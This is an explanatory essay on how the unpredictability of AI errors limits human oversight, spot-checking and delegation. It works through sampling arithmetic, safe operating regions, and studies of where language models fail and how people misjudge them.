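# What unpredictable AI errors mean for human oversight, spot-checking and delegation

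## Why oversight depends on knowing where a system will fail

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor an AI system's work and step in when it goes wrong. Regulators rely heavily on it. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of every system the Act classes as high-risk. The systems people oversee range from programs that flag bleeding on brain scans; to large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and generate more; to AI agents, which use these models to carry out multi-step tasks.

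Supervisors rarely check everything with equal care. They look where they expect trouble, which works fairly well with human colleagues. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) points out that human errors tend to occur at the edges of a person's knowledge, to cluster, and to come with an admission of not knowing. Institutions have built safeguards around such patterns. Hospital staff, for example, mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterwards. Supervisors of AI systems mostly keep the habit of checking the cases that look risky and trusting the rest, which is sensible only if they know roughly which cases are risky.

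### Error rate and error predictability

A system's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong. Its error predictability is how well a given observer can tell, before seeing the result, which cases the system will get wrong. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and this affects how many hours people spend overseeing it.

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 replies to customers and gets 30 wrong, an error rate of 3%. All 30 errors are among the 50 replies about refunds in a foreign currency. A clerk who knows this reads those 50, corrects the 30 and sends the other 950 unread. At six minutes per reply read, the job takes five hours.

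Now suppose the 30 errors could be anywhere in the thousand replies. If the clerk reads 50 replies at random, they will contain one or two errors on average, and about one time in five they will contain none. To cover 27 of the 30 errors on average, the clerk must read 900 replies, which takes ninety hours. Even a clerk who skips only two replies runs a 6% risk of sending out a mistake. A clerk with a rough idea of where the errors are falls between these extremes, and can mark out 200 replies that contain 20 of them.

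| What the clerk knows beforehand | Replies read | Errors among them (average) | Errors sent unread (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 errors lie in a recognisable group of 50 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| A recognisable group of 200 holds 20 of the errors | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Only that the error rate is 3% | 50 | 1.5 | 28.5 |
| Only that the error rate is 3% | 200 | 6 | 24 |
| Only that the error rate is 3% | 900 | 27 | 3 |

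The position paper *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the same point with six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of journeys. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can look out of the window and decide whether to set off. Two more fail on combinations of bends and fog, which makes their failures slightly harder to predict. The last two fail in no simple pattern related to either condition. All six have the same average success rate, so that figure doesn't show how their failures differ. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of standard tests of AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

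Predictability is not valuable by itself, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should nonetheless prioritize it over performance. The arithmetic above does not support a claim that strong. If the second system in the example made 3 errors instead of 30, many firms would choose it over the first and not check its output.

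### Predictable to whom

An error that astonishes a customer may be routine to an engineer who has seen the logs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this into its definition. Take a family *F* of predictors, limited by the data, time and computing power they may use. Each predictor *p* assigns every case a probability of success, and a scoring rule *S* penalises the distance between that probability and the actual outcome *v*. The unpredictability of the system, relative to *F*, is the average penalty of the best predictor in the family:

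Q = min over *p* in *F* of E[ S(*p*, *v*) ]

Enlarging *F* can only lower Q or leave it unchanged. So the same system may be unpredictable to a user with ten minutes' experience, fairly predictable to a statistician with a year of records, and more predictable still to someone who can read the model's internal estimate of its own success. Some unpredictability may remain however much *F* is enlarged. If a system succeeds on a task 70% of the time by chance, the best possible forecast is 70%. That forecast's Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.21 rather than zero.

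An observer who knows only the error rate forecasts a 3% chance of error for each of the 1,000 replies and gets a Brier score of about 0.029. One who knows about the foreign refunds forecasts 60% for those 50 replies and zero for the others, and scores 0.012. The gap looks small because errors are rare, but the first observer would need ninety hours of reading and the second only five. A good average score is therefore a poor guide to how much checking an error forecast will save.

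An older version of the idea comes from writing on very capable AI in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Its entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you if you cannot systematically predict its errors. Share prices, for example, are sometimes badly wrong, but an ordinary investor cannot say beforehand which ones or in which direction. Similarly, a casual player should treat an odd move by a strong chess program as probably good, but a grandmaster with hours to study it might be right to doubt it.

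People can also be wrong about how well they can predict a system. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, distinguish a user's feeling of being able to predict a system from the demonstrated ability to do so. People decide where to look for errors based on that feeling, so they can miss errors when it exceeds their actual ability.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from simple arithmetic that contains three kinds of surprise. A language model that can add fifty-digit numbers fails when a user types "Add 3913 and 92". It may succeed if the user types "3913 + 92 =" instead, or sends the first request again. Although the sums are dated, the distinctions between these surprises are useful for any system.

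The most familiar kind of unpredictability is variation between tasks that look alike. A user sees the model get a long sum right and concludes that it will get short ones right too, because a person would. AI ability is less regular than human ability (researchers speak of a jagged frontier), so success on one task may be poor evidence of success on a similar one. More data can help. A statistician with thousands of logged sums might find that the failures correlate with a feature no user thinks to check, such as the number of digits carried.

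Whether a model gets a task right can depend partly on how the user phrases it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures this by what it calls accessibility, the probability that a model succeeds on a question across different phrasings with the same meaning. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly however they are phrased has the same average score as one that answers every question correctly under 60% of phrasings. But if five colleagues each put the same question in their own words, all five get the right answer on 60% of questions with the first model and on only about 8% (0.6⁵) with the second, although at least one of them gets it on about 99%. A manager who tests a request in one wording therefore learns much less about the second model than about the first.

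Repeated runs vary because developers usually let chance play a part in how a language model picks its words. The same request, sent twice, can produce a right answer and a wrong one. Two terms that Schuff and colleagues borrow from the theory of uncertainty apply here. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having observed too little, and aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing being observed. Study can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but when the uncertainty is aleatory, it can at most show which tasks are unstable and how often they go wrong.

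It is also easy to mistake consistency across runs for correctness. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its success rate over repeated runs. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, while one that fails every time gets the maximum score of 1. A supervisor who runs a request three times and compares the answers will notice errors that change between runs, but will be falsely reassured if the same error appears each time.

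Evaluators of AI models use a similar division when they report margins of error. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, distinguishes three sources of variance: differences across questions, differences across runs, and the way evaluators write the prompts or score the answers. It gives intervals only for the first. A narrow margin of error on a published score may leave out the other two, which could also surprise a user.

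### Oversight, spot-checking and delegation

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening where necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines oversight more narrowly, as correcting the normal chain of decisions from outside it. Under this narrower definition, a doctor who must sign every automated report is doing part of the task, while a doctor who watches the stream of reports and can halt it is overseeing. Gaube and colleagues' definition would cover both, and it is more convenient here because both doctors face the same problem with errors.

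An overseer has to know when to look for errors, which depends on how predictable they are, and has to recognise an error when looking at one. The detection rate is the probability that a reviewer who examines a wrong output notices that it is wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers both knowing when to look and recognising errors. A person can meet the other three conditions and still look in the wrong place.

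Spot-checking, which means reviewing only a sample of outputs chosen at random or by some rule, has a long history outside AI. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100% of the items in an account to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, illustrates the need for sampling in manufacturing with wartime bullets. Test-firing every bullet would leave none to ship, but without any testing the army might discover the duds only in battle.

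Both traditions use samples chiefly to judge a whole batch. Random selection works for this even when nobody knows where the defects lie, and an inspector who finds too many can send the batch back. A supervisor of AI often wants a spot-check to catch errors before they do harm. Random selection catches errors only in proportion to the share of outputs read. To catch more without reading more, the supervisor has to predict where the system is likely to fail and check those outputs first.

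*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes delegation as a series of decisions about who does which task, together with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. The person who delegates must decide before there is any output to inspect, so foresight matters most in delegation. Tomašev and colleagues therefore ask that a human delegator have an accurate picture of how well the system performs. They also list task features that affect the decision, including how much effort it takes to verify the result and whether the result can be undone.

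### The argument

With these terms in place, the case against relying on partial human checks runs as follows.

1. Capable AI systems still make errors.
2. People cannot tell in advance where those errors will fall.
3. Reviewers often miss errors in outputs that they do examine.
4. Checking every output is costly.
5. No substitute for human foresight is good enough to show where to look.

When an AI system's errors are unpredictable, checking only part of its work gives less assurance than it seems to, and people need to base decisions to delegate on something other than a forecast of where the system will fail.

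Each premise is a matter of degree. The first is beyond dispute as stated, but three errors in a thousand call for different precautions from three in a million. Schneier and Sanders give a strong form of the second, writing that language models' errors come "at seemingly random times", without clustering by topic. For many purposes, it is enough that users can predict only some of the errors. The clerk who can pick out 200 replies containing 20 of the errors has some foresight but still lets ten through. If this weaker form were also false, users could recognise a safe operating region, a set of tasks in which they could leave the system unchecked.

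Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, assert versions of the third and fourth premises. They say that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch AI agents' errors, and that agents produce actions and text faster than users can meaningfully review them. How much either premise matters again depends on the numbers. Missing 5% of errors is a nuisance, but missing 70% is a far more serious problem. The effort of checking has to be compared with the harm an undetected error would do and the effort of doing the work by hand. The two premises are also linked, because a reviewer can usually notice more by spending longer on each output.

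The fifth premise concerns who or what can predict where a system will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists three possibilities: people, the system itself through its stated or internal confidence, and a separate model trained on records of past successes and failures. Whether either of the last two is "good enough" depends on how much harm an error would do, so a forecast that is adequate for film recommendations may be useless for prescriptions.

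*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) works out how much less assurance a partial check gives than a full one in a simple case, where a document has either no false claims or a few, and a reviewer checks some of its claims at random. If *f* of the document's *n* claims are false and the reviewer checks *b* of them, the probability *q* that the document passes is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from the *n* − *f* true ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *b* from all *n*. If the reviewer initially gave the document a probability *p* of being free of false claims, a pass raises that to *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

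If a report of 40 claims is equally likely to contain no false claims or two, a reviewer who checks five and finds nothing wrong has learned little about whether it is sound. A faulty report would pass this check 76% of the time, so passing raises the probability that the report is sound from 50% to just 57%. Bańka and Chudziak calculate that raising it to 80% would require checking 5 claims in a report of 10, but 40 in a report of 80. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every false claim on reading it. If the reviewer had only a 50% chance of recognising each one, passing the five-claim check would raise the probability to 53% instead of 57%.

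The calculation also shows which premises matter most. It assumes that the reviewer picks claims at random because they can't predict where the errors will be. If the reviewer knew that any false claims would be among five particular ones, and could recognise them, checking those five would be enough. A reviewer who believes this without knowing it will check the same number of claims and feel just as sure, which makes a partial check seem better than it is. If the second or fifth premise is false, targeted checking works. If the fourth is false, people can read everything, though the third would still limit how much that helps.

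## Whether there is a range of tasks in which AI can be trusted unchecked

If users could identify a range of tasks in which AI can be trusted without checking, they would have less need to predict individual errors. The obvious candidates are tasks that people find easy.

### What a safe operating region requires

A safe operating region has to be a set of tasks that the user can recognise before seeing any output, such as adding two numbers below 100. "Sums that the model gets right" does not qualify, because the user would need to know the answers first.

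The user also has to decide how many errors are acceptable. Let ε be the largest share of wrong results the user will let through, *e* the system's error rate on the tasks the user sends from the region, and *d* the detection rate of whoever reviews the outputs. The region is safe if

*e*(1 − *d*) ≤ ε

If ε is 0.1%, a system that errs on 0.05% of tasks needs no review. A system that errs on 5% of tasks also meets this threshold if reviewers notice 99% of its errors, since only 0.05% of results are then both wrong and unnoticed. But someone has to check every output of the second system, so delegating tasks to it saves work only if each check is quick.

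Engineers of self-driving vehicles have a similar concept, the operational design domain, the set of conditions a vehicle is meant to handle. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) extends it to AI agents and treats every guarantee as void outside the certified conditions. The conditions can include rules as well as physical limits. For instance, a robot may be able to steer through a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy may bar it from the corridor at certain hours.

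Saying that a system makes no errors on a range of tasks is a much stronger claim than saying that its error rate there is below a stated bound, and it is harder to support. One wrong answer disproves it, and no random sample of right answers can prove it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a company that will accept a customer-support model only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations end in a serious failure. If the company tests a random sample of the conversations its customers really have, 119 in a row without a serious failure would be enough. If one conversation fails, the company needs 188 in total. That failure disproves the claim that the model never fails seriously, but the company can still show that the rate is below 2.5%. A tighter bound requires more testing, and a bound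 of 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a serious failure.

These figures assume that the conversations are independent and that the testers recognise every failure. They also hold only for that company's mix of customers. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, about 87% of the answers would be right. For a user with the opposite mix, about 59% would be. The error rate in reading comprehension could therefore be tolerable for the first user but not for the second.

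### The 2024 search for an easy region

Zhou and colleagues, whose arithmetic example appeared earlier, published the best-known search for a safe operating region in *Nature* in 2024. They tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from the open BLOOM project. Some were "raw" models trained only to continue text. Developers had tuned the others to follow instructions, often with human feedback. None used outside tools or the long step-by-step reasoning of current systems, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because the researchers measured difficulty for people, errors by models and mistakes by reviewers on the same tasks.

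| Benchmark | Task | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How obscure the city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings |
| Transforms | Rearrange or edit information, such as extracting the domain from an email address | Length of the text and amount of editing |

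Zhou and colleagues used the first of two human studies to put these measures on a common scale. Participants, mostly non-experts recruited online, judged how likely people were to fail at sample tasks. The researchers used these answers to score every item from 0 to 100, the percentage of average people expected to fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored about 50.

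The researchers then put each item to the models in 15 wordings, taken from or inspired by textbooks, exams and the internet. This produced about 4.2 million answers, which simple programs classified as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant answer could be a refusal, an excuse or text that did not address the question. Most evaluations count avoidance as failure, but it is much safer for oversight than a plausible wrong answer, because the user can see that the task is not done.

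On all five benchmarks, the models succeeded less often as tasks became harder for humans, and the correlations were high in every case except BLOOM on addition. A user who expected more trouble with longer anagrams or more obscure cities would have been right. This counts against the strongest version of the premise that people cannot tell where errors will fall.

The models made fewer errors on easier items, but they still got some of the easiest ones wrong. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest items right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions from the easiest up to medium difficulty.

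A model's errors can correlate strongly with task difficulty even if there is no level of difficulty at which it is always right. Suppose that tasks come in five levels of difficulty. One model succeeds on 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% as difficulty rises, and another on 100%, 100%, 50%, 0% and 0%. Both average 50% and do worse on harder tasks, but only the second has levels at which a user could stop checking. Zhou and colleagues' measure of difficulty concordance captures this difference, because it is highest when a model succeeds on everything up to some level and fails on everything beyond it. By this measure, the tuned models matched human difficulty less well than the raw ones, even though they got more answers right.

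The researchers also checked whether badly chosen prompt wordings caused the problem. Tuned models were less sensitive to wording than raw ones, but their performance still varied somewhat with wording on both easy and hard items. Certain wordings produced fewer errors on hard items but more on easy ones, so a user who chose a wording because it worked on hard questions could have ended up with more errors on easy ones.

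A model could also create a safe region by declining whatever it cannot do. However, tuned models gave wrong answers where raw models had often avoided the question, and GPT-4 almost never avoided one. Avoidance also did not rise reliably with difficulty, so a user could not assume that a model would decline questions beyond its ability. Much of the older models' avoidance consisted of irrelevant text rather than admissions of their limits, but a user would rarely have mistaken that text for an answer. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes work by one of the study's co-authors on restoring a safe region by making models decline when their confidence is low, while taking account of how hard people find the question.

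In the second human study, Zhou and colleagues tested whether reviewers could make up for the models' errors. Participants marked each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake was to accept an incorrect answer as correct. The researchers found a safe region, where both this mistake and model errors were rare, only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Both are simple to verify. Anyone can compare the letters of a proposed word with the letters in the puzzle, whereas checking which is the largest city within 98 km of Altea takes some research. Participants recognised that hard items were difficult but still accepted many wrong answers to them.

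Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples of similar lapses in newer models, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" when given "myyum", the letters of "yummy". The researchers picked the examples to show that such lapses persisted, so the collection does not measure how often the lapses happened. Few people would predict the "mummy" error, but a three-line program that counts letters would detect it every time.

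### A test made of easy tasks

Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all at Google, tested whether this improvement has made simple tasks safe to leave unchecked. They gave 18 recent models 544 prompts that most people can handle without special knowledge. One was to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them in the front of a picture. Another was to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

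The prompts form 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same logic and difficulty. Four people attempted each original without calculators, search or AI, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of them succeeded. They also removed families with ambiguous questions or faulty reference answers.

Every model answered every prompt six times. If *c* of the *n* = 6 answers are correct, the chance that a random draw of *k* answers contains at least one correct answer is

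pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and the chance that all *k* are correct is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose a model gets five of its six answers right. Its success rate on a single try is 83%. Any four answers must include a correct one, so pass@4 is 100%. Of the 15 ways to choose four answers, only five leave out the wrong one, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

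Kelly and colleagues score a whole family by multiplying its four prompts' pass^4 scores, which gives the chance that 16 attempts, four at each prompt, all succeed. If the model in the example answers the other three prompts perfectly, it gets 23 of 24 answers right but scores only 33% for the family. The results for the five best models were as follows.

| Model | One try | All 16 attempts | All 16, mathematical and symbolic tasks | All 16, vision tasks |
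|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

The drop from the first column to the second is partly arithmetic. If a model had a 97% chance of success on each attempt and its errors were independent, it would succeed on all 16 attempts only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their failures clustered on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors came almost entirely from prompts that it got wrong every time, so a user who repeated the question would have learned nothing. Someone who asks one of these questions once faces an error rate of 2% to 4% with the top five models. The second column matters more to a company that runs such a task repeatedly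 in an automated process.

The families also show that a model's success on one task does little to predict its success on similar tasks, even when they differ only in details. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. A model's chance of completing all four prompts without a failure was only 2 to 8 percentage points higher than if its failures on them were unrelated.

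However, different models tended to fail on the same member of a family, so these failures are not pure chance. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. It accounted for 78 failed answers, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. Something about that variant makes it hard for AI models, though the people who audited the family judged all four prompts to have the same logic. In principle, someone could discover what it is and use it to define a range of tasks in which AI can be trusted unchecked, but a user who goes by how easy a task looks would miss it.

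Kelly and colleagues then compared people's success with the models'. Mathematical and symbolic tasks were the hardest for people, who got 76% correct, and the easiest for models, which got 98%. Vision tasks were the easiest for people, at 84%, and the hardest for models, at 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

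Agreement among people did not identify safer items either, so these results don't support trusting AI unchecked on tasks that everyone gets right. Models answered 89% of the originals correctly when all four people had solved them, and 93% when only three had. The order was the same within vision tasks, within spatial tasks, and within reasoning and language tasks, so the mix of categories probably does not explain the difference. Of the 86 originals that all four people solved, 60 got at least one wrong answer from a model.

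### How much the selection of prompts matters

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that models had failed. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they applied a similar rule to the variants with seven models. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. Before the test began, they had therefore discarded easy tasks that every model handled, so the exam cannot show how common such tasks are.

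Software engineers have long known that it is risky to infer error rates from tests like this. Zhao distinguishes testing that hunts for faults from testing that estimates how often a system will fail in use. The two can give very different results. In an old study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the recorded faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running, so a program with many such faults could still be very reliable.

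The same reasoning applies to the exam. Suppose 1% of a user's easy requests resemble the exam's prompts, and a model gets 3% of those wrong and makes no errors on the rest. It will then get 3 easy requests in 10,000 wrong, which many users would accept without checking. If all of the user's easy requests resemble the exam's prompts, it will get 3 in 100 wrong. Someone would have to sample the user's real requests to find out which rate is closer to the truth.

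Selection may also exaggerate the mismatch between people and models, because the researchers left out most of the tasks that both find easy, which are evidence of agreement. Kelly and colleagues accept that only the order of the categories is comparable, since the human figures come from all 315 candidate originals and the model figures from the 136 that remained after selection. Some of the human errors were also clerical slips that tools would prevent. For example, when asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three people out of four left one out or added one.

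The finding about unanimous success covers a narrower range of difficulty than it may seem, because it compares tasks that four out of four people solved with tasks that three out of four solved. These groups overlap heavily: a task that 90% of people can do has a 66% chance of landing in the first and a 29% chance of landing in the second. The comparison therefore cannot show that human difficulty is a useless guide across the wide range that Zhou and colleagues studied, from three-letter anagrams to hundred-digit sums. The negative correlation across categories cannot show this either, because it compares different kinds of task, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty within each kind. AI can be more likely to get a long sum wrong than a short one even if it is more reliable at sums overall than at counting mugs.

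How the prompts were selected probably does not explain all the failures. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so nobody had written the prompts to catch those models. All of them still failed on some prompts, though the best did so rarely. Their answers may have had some influence on the final selection, because the researchers used outputs from tested models when they audited the prompts and when they chose which variant to drop from each family. The easy end of the scale is also the part that matters for deciding which tasks can go unchecked. Together, the two studies suggest that how hard people find a task is useful for ranking tasks of the same kind by risk, but that being easy for a person is not enough to justify leaving the output unread when errors would be serious.

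### Narrower regions

More specific rules do better. For example, any user can tell in advance whether a request includes an image, and requests with images carry much of the risk. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam. The nine best models got all 16 attempts right on 83% to 97% of text-only families, but on 64% to 89% of families with images. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 98.3% on mathematical and symbolic tasks.

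That figure comes from only 40 families. Even a perfect record on 40 families would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failures in up to 7% of similar ones. The figure also depends on the model's settings, since the same model scored 57% on these tasks when Kelly and colleagues turned its reasoning effort down to low. But the prompts were probably harder for models than ordinary text requests. The exam makes it plausible that models have very low error rates on some kinds of text-only tasks, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on the error rate that a user could rely on.

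Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) measured the size of such regions in *PredictaBoard*. They trained simple programs to estimate, from a question's text alone, how likely a given model was to answer it correctly. They defined the predictably valid region as the largest share of questions they could accept while keeping the model's error rate on those questions below a chosen limit. They tried 12 programs on each of 41 models, using a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The best pairs of program and model kept a good share of the questions at a 20% limit. The share fell sharply at 10% and 5%, and below 5% it was close to zero for every pair. The regions were also smaller on a second set of questions unlike those used for training.

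The best model in that study answered only 75% of the questions correctly, so it had far more errors to screen out than current models do. A model that answers 97% correctly meets a 5% error limit on the whole test without any screening. As models improve, it will matter more whether anyone can find ranges of tasks with error rates of 1% or 0.1%. PredictaBoard's results at strict limits are a reason for caution about this.

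Testing every task in a range can sometimes establish that a model makes no errors there. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, defines a model's zero-error horizon as the largest size up to which it solves every instance of a problem. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, correctly multiplied every pair of whole numbers up to 126, a total of 15,876 multiplications, but got 127 × 82 wrong. When asked whether a string of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones, it was right for every string of up to four digits but failed on 11000. Sato made the model answer without a calculator or written reasoning.

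A model can have a high average accuracy and still have a low horizon. Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but its horizon was only 42. Sato also found that larger Qwen models had relatively more trouble with multiplications that involved carrying, as a person might. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that difficulty is a fair guide to errors within one kind of task.

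The guarantee covers only one model and one exact wording. A smaller Qwen model had a horizon of 15 with one prompt but made an error at size 13 when Sato rephrased the request. Exhaustive testing also quickly becomes infeasible as inputs get longer, since there are over two billion strings of ones and zeros up to 30 digits long. For a task like handling billing disputes, nobody can list every possible case.

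### Certificates and automatic checks

For tasks that nobody can list in full, researchers have turned to statistical certificates. *C-SafeGen* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the risk that a particular configuration of a language model will produce unsafe text. The bound holds with a probability that the user chooses. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) offers similar guarantees for AI models that judge whether other models' outputs are safe. These methods bound the failure rate but don't identify which outputs will fail, so they suit only users who can tolerate errors up to that bound.

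Some bounds set a minimum on the risk rather than a maximum. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, estimate the chance that a model will produce harmful output in response to a single prompt. Their main advance is an efficient way to prove a minimum for that chance, even when it is tiny. Such a proof can show that a prompt falls outside a safe region, but not that it falls inside one. Many practical schemes also accept outputs above some confidence score without offering a guarantee. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, choose their threshold using one sample of answers and state that they give no bound on the error rate for later ones.

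A certificate also stops applying when conditions change. The one in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* holds only while the model's weights, the way it selects words, its standing instructions and the mix of incoming prompts all stay the same. Zhao adds the documents a system retrieves, its filters and the rules that route requests between models. A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep most of these fixed. A customer of an online service often cannot, and may not know when the provider changes something. Neither can stop the mix of prompts from changing. If a support desk certifies its system in spring and a new tariff brings a different kind of complaint in summer, the certificate no longer applies, even if the software is the same.

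Regions that rely on detecting errors can hold up better under such changes, because a good check works wherever the errors fall. Counting letters exposes a wrong anagram from any model, old or new. But the check has to cover everything that can go wrong. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, points out that many automatic checks confirm that a proposed answer is valid but not that it is complete. If a model solves *x*² = 9 and reports only *x* = 3, substituting 3 into the equation won't reveal that the model missed −3. Yin argues that a check can guarantee completeness only for properties that someone can specify formally, which excludes open-ended work such as medical diagnosis or checking facts about the world.

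Formal mathematics comes closest to an area where people don't need to foresee AI errors, because a proof checker such as Lean verifies every logical step and rejects a faulty proof however unexpected the fault is. But the checker doesn't test whether the statement being proved is the intended one, and an AI system may have translated that statement from ordinary language. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined translations that Lean accepted as well-formed but that an AI-based test of faithfulness rejected. Human reviewers agreed that about four in five of these differed in meaning from the original. Users therefore still have to read the statement, even if they skip the proof.

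## How people form expectations about where AI will fail, and how good they are

Where there is no proof checker, people decide which AI outputs to trust based on what they have seen of the system, which is usually very little. A manager who has read twenty replies drafted by a language model has to guess how it will handle the next thousand, including kinds of request that have not come up before.

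### Generalising from a few answers

An interviewer can learn a lot about a person from a few hard questions and skip the easy ones, because someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions. Inferring ability this way works badly with AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people saw how an agent did on one task and guessed how it would do on another. They guessed well for humans but poorly for language models.

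Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume that what is easy or hard for humans is also easy or hard for AI. As a result, people conclude that an AI system is bad in general when it fails at something humans find easy, and good in general when it succeeds at something humans find hard. In laboratory experiments, this assumption distorted people's beliefs in predictable ways and could lead them to make poor choices about whether to use AI. Dreyfuss and Raux also found signs of it in a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice.

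Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise across a much wider range of tasks. They describe this pattern with a "human generalization function", which gives the probability a person assigns to a model answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to another question *x*′.

Survey respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples of this, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests. The tasks ranged from law and literature to puzzles about which player ends up in which position on a football pitch.

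Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's beliefs. For instance, people saw no link between a question about a television sitcom and one about arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages, using earlier responses to pick pairs that were more likely to change beliefs.

They also trained programs to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. The best was based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A simpler program, which used only whether the AI's first answer was right, scored 60%. People therefore generalise in fairly consistent ways. They also pay more attention to failures. BERT predicted an average 46% chance of a change in belief after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

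### How a better model can do worse

Expectations matter because people use them to decide which tasks to give a model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. After a few trials, the user correctly concludes that the weaker model can do only arithmetic. The user sees the stronger model solve a problem in multivariable calculus, concludes that it is good at mathematics, and gives it all the questions.

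| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy on those questions | 100% | 67% |
| Net value if an error costs half what a right answer is worth | 100 | 150 |
| Net value if an error costs three times what a right answer is worth | 100 | −100 |

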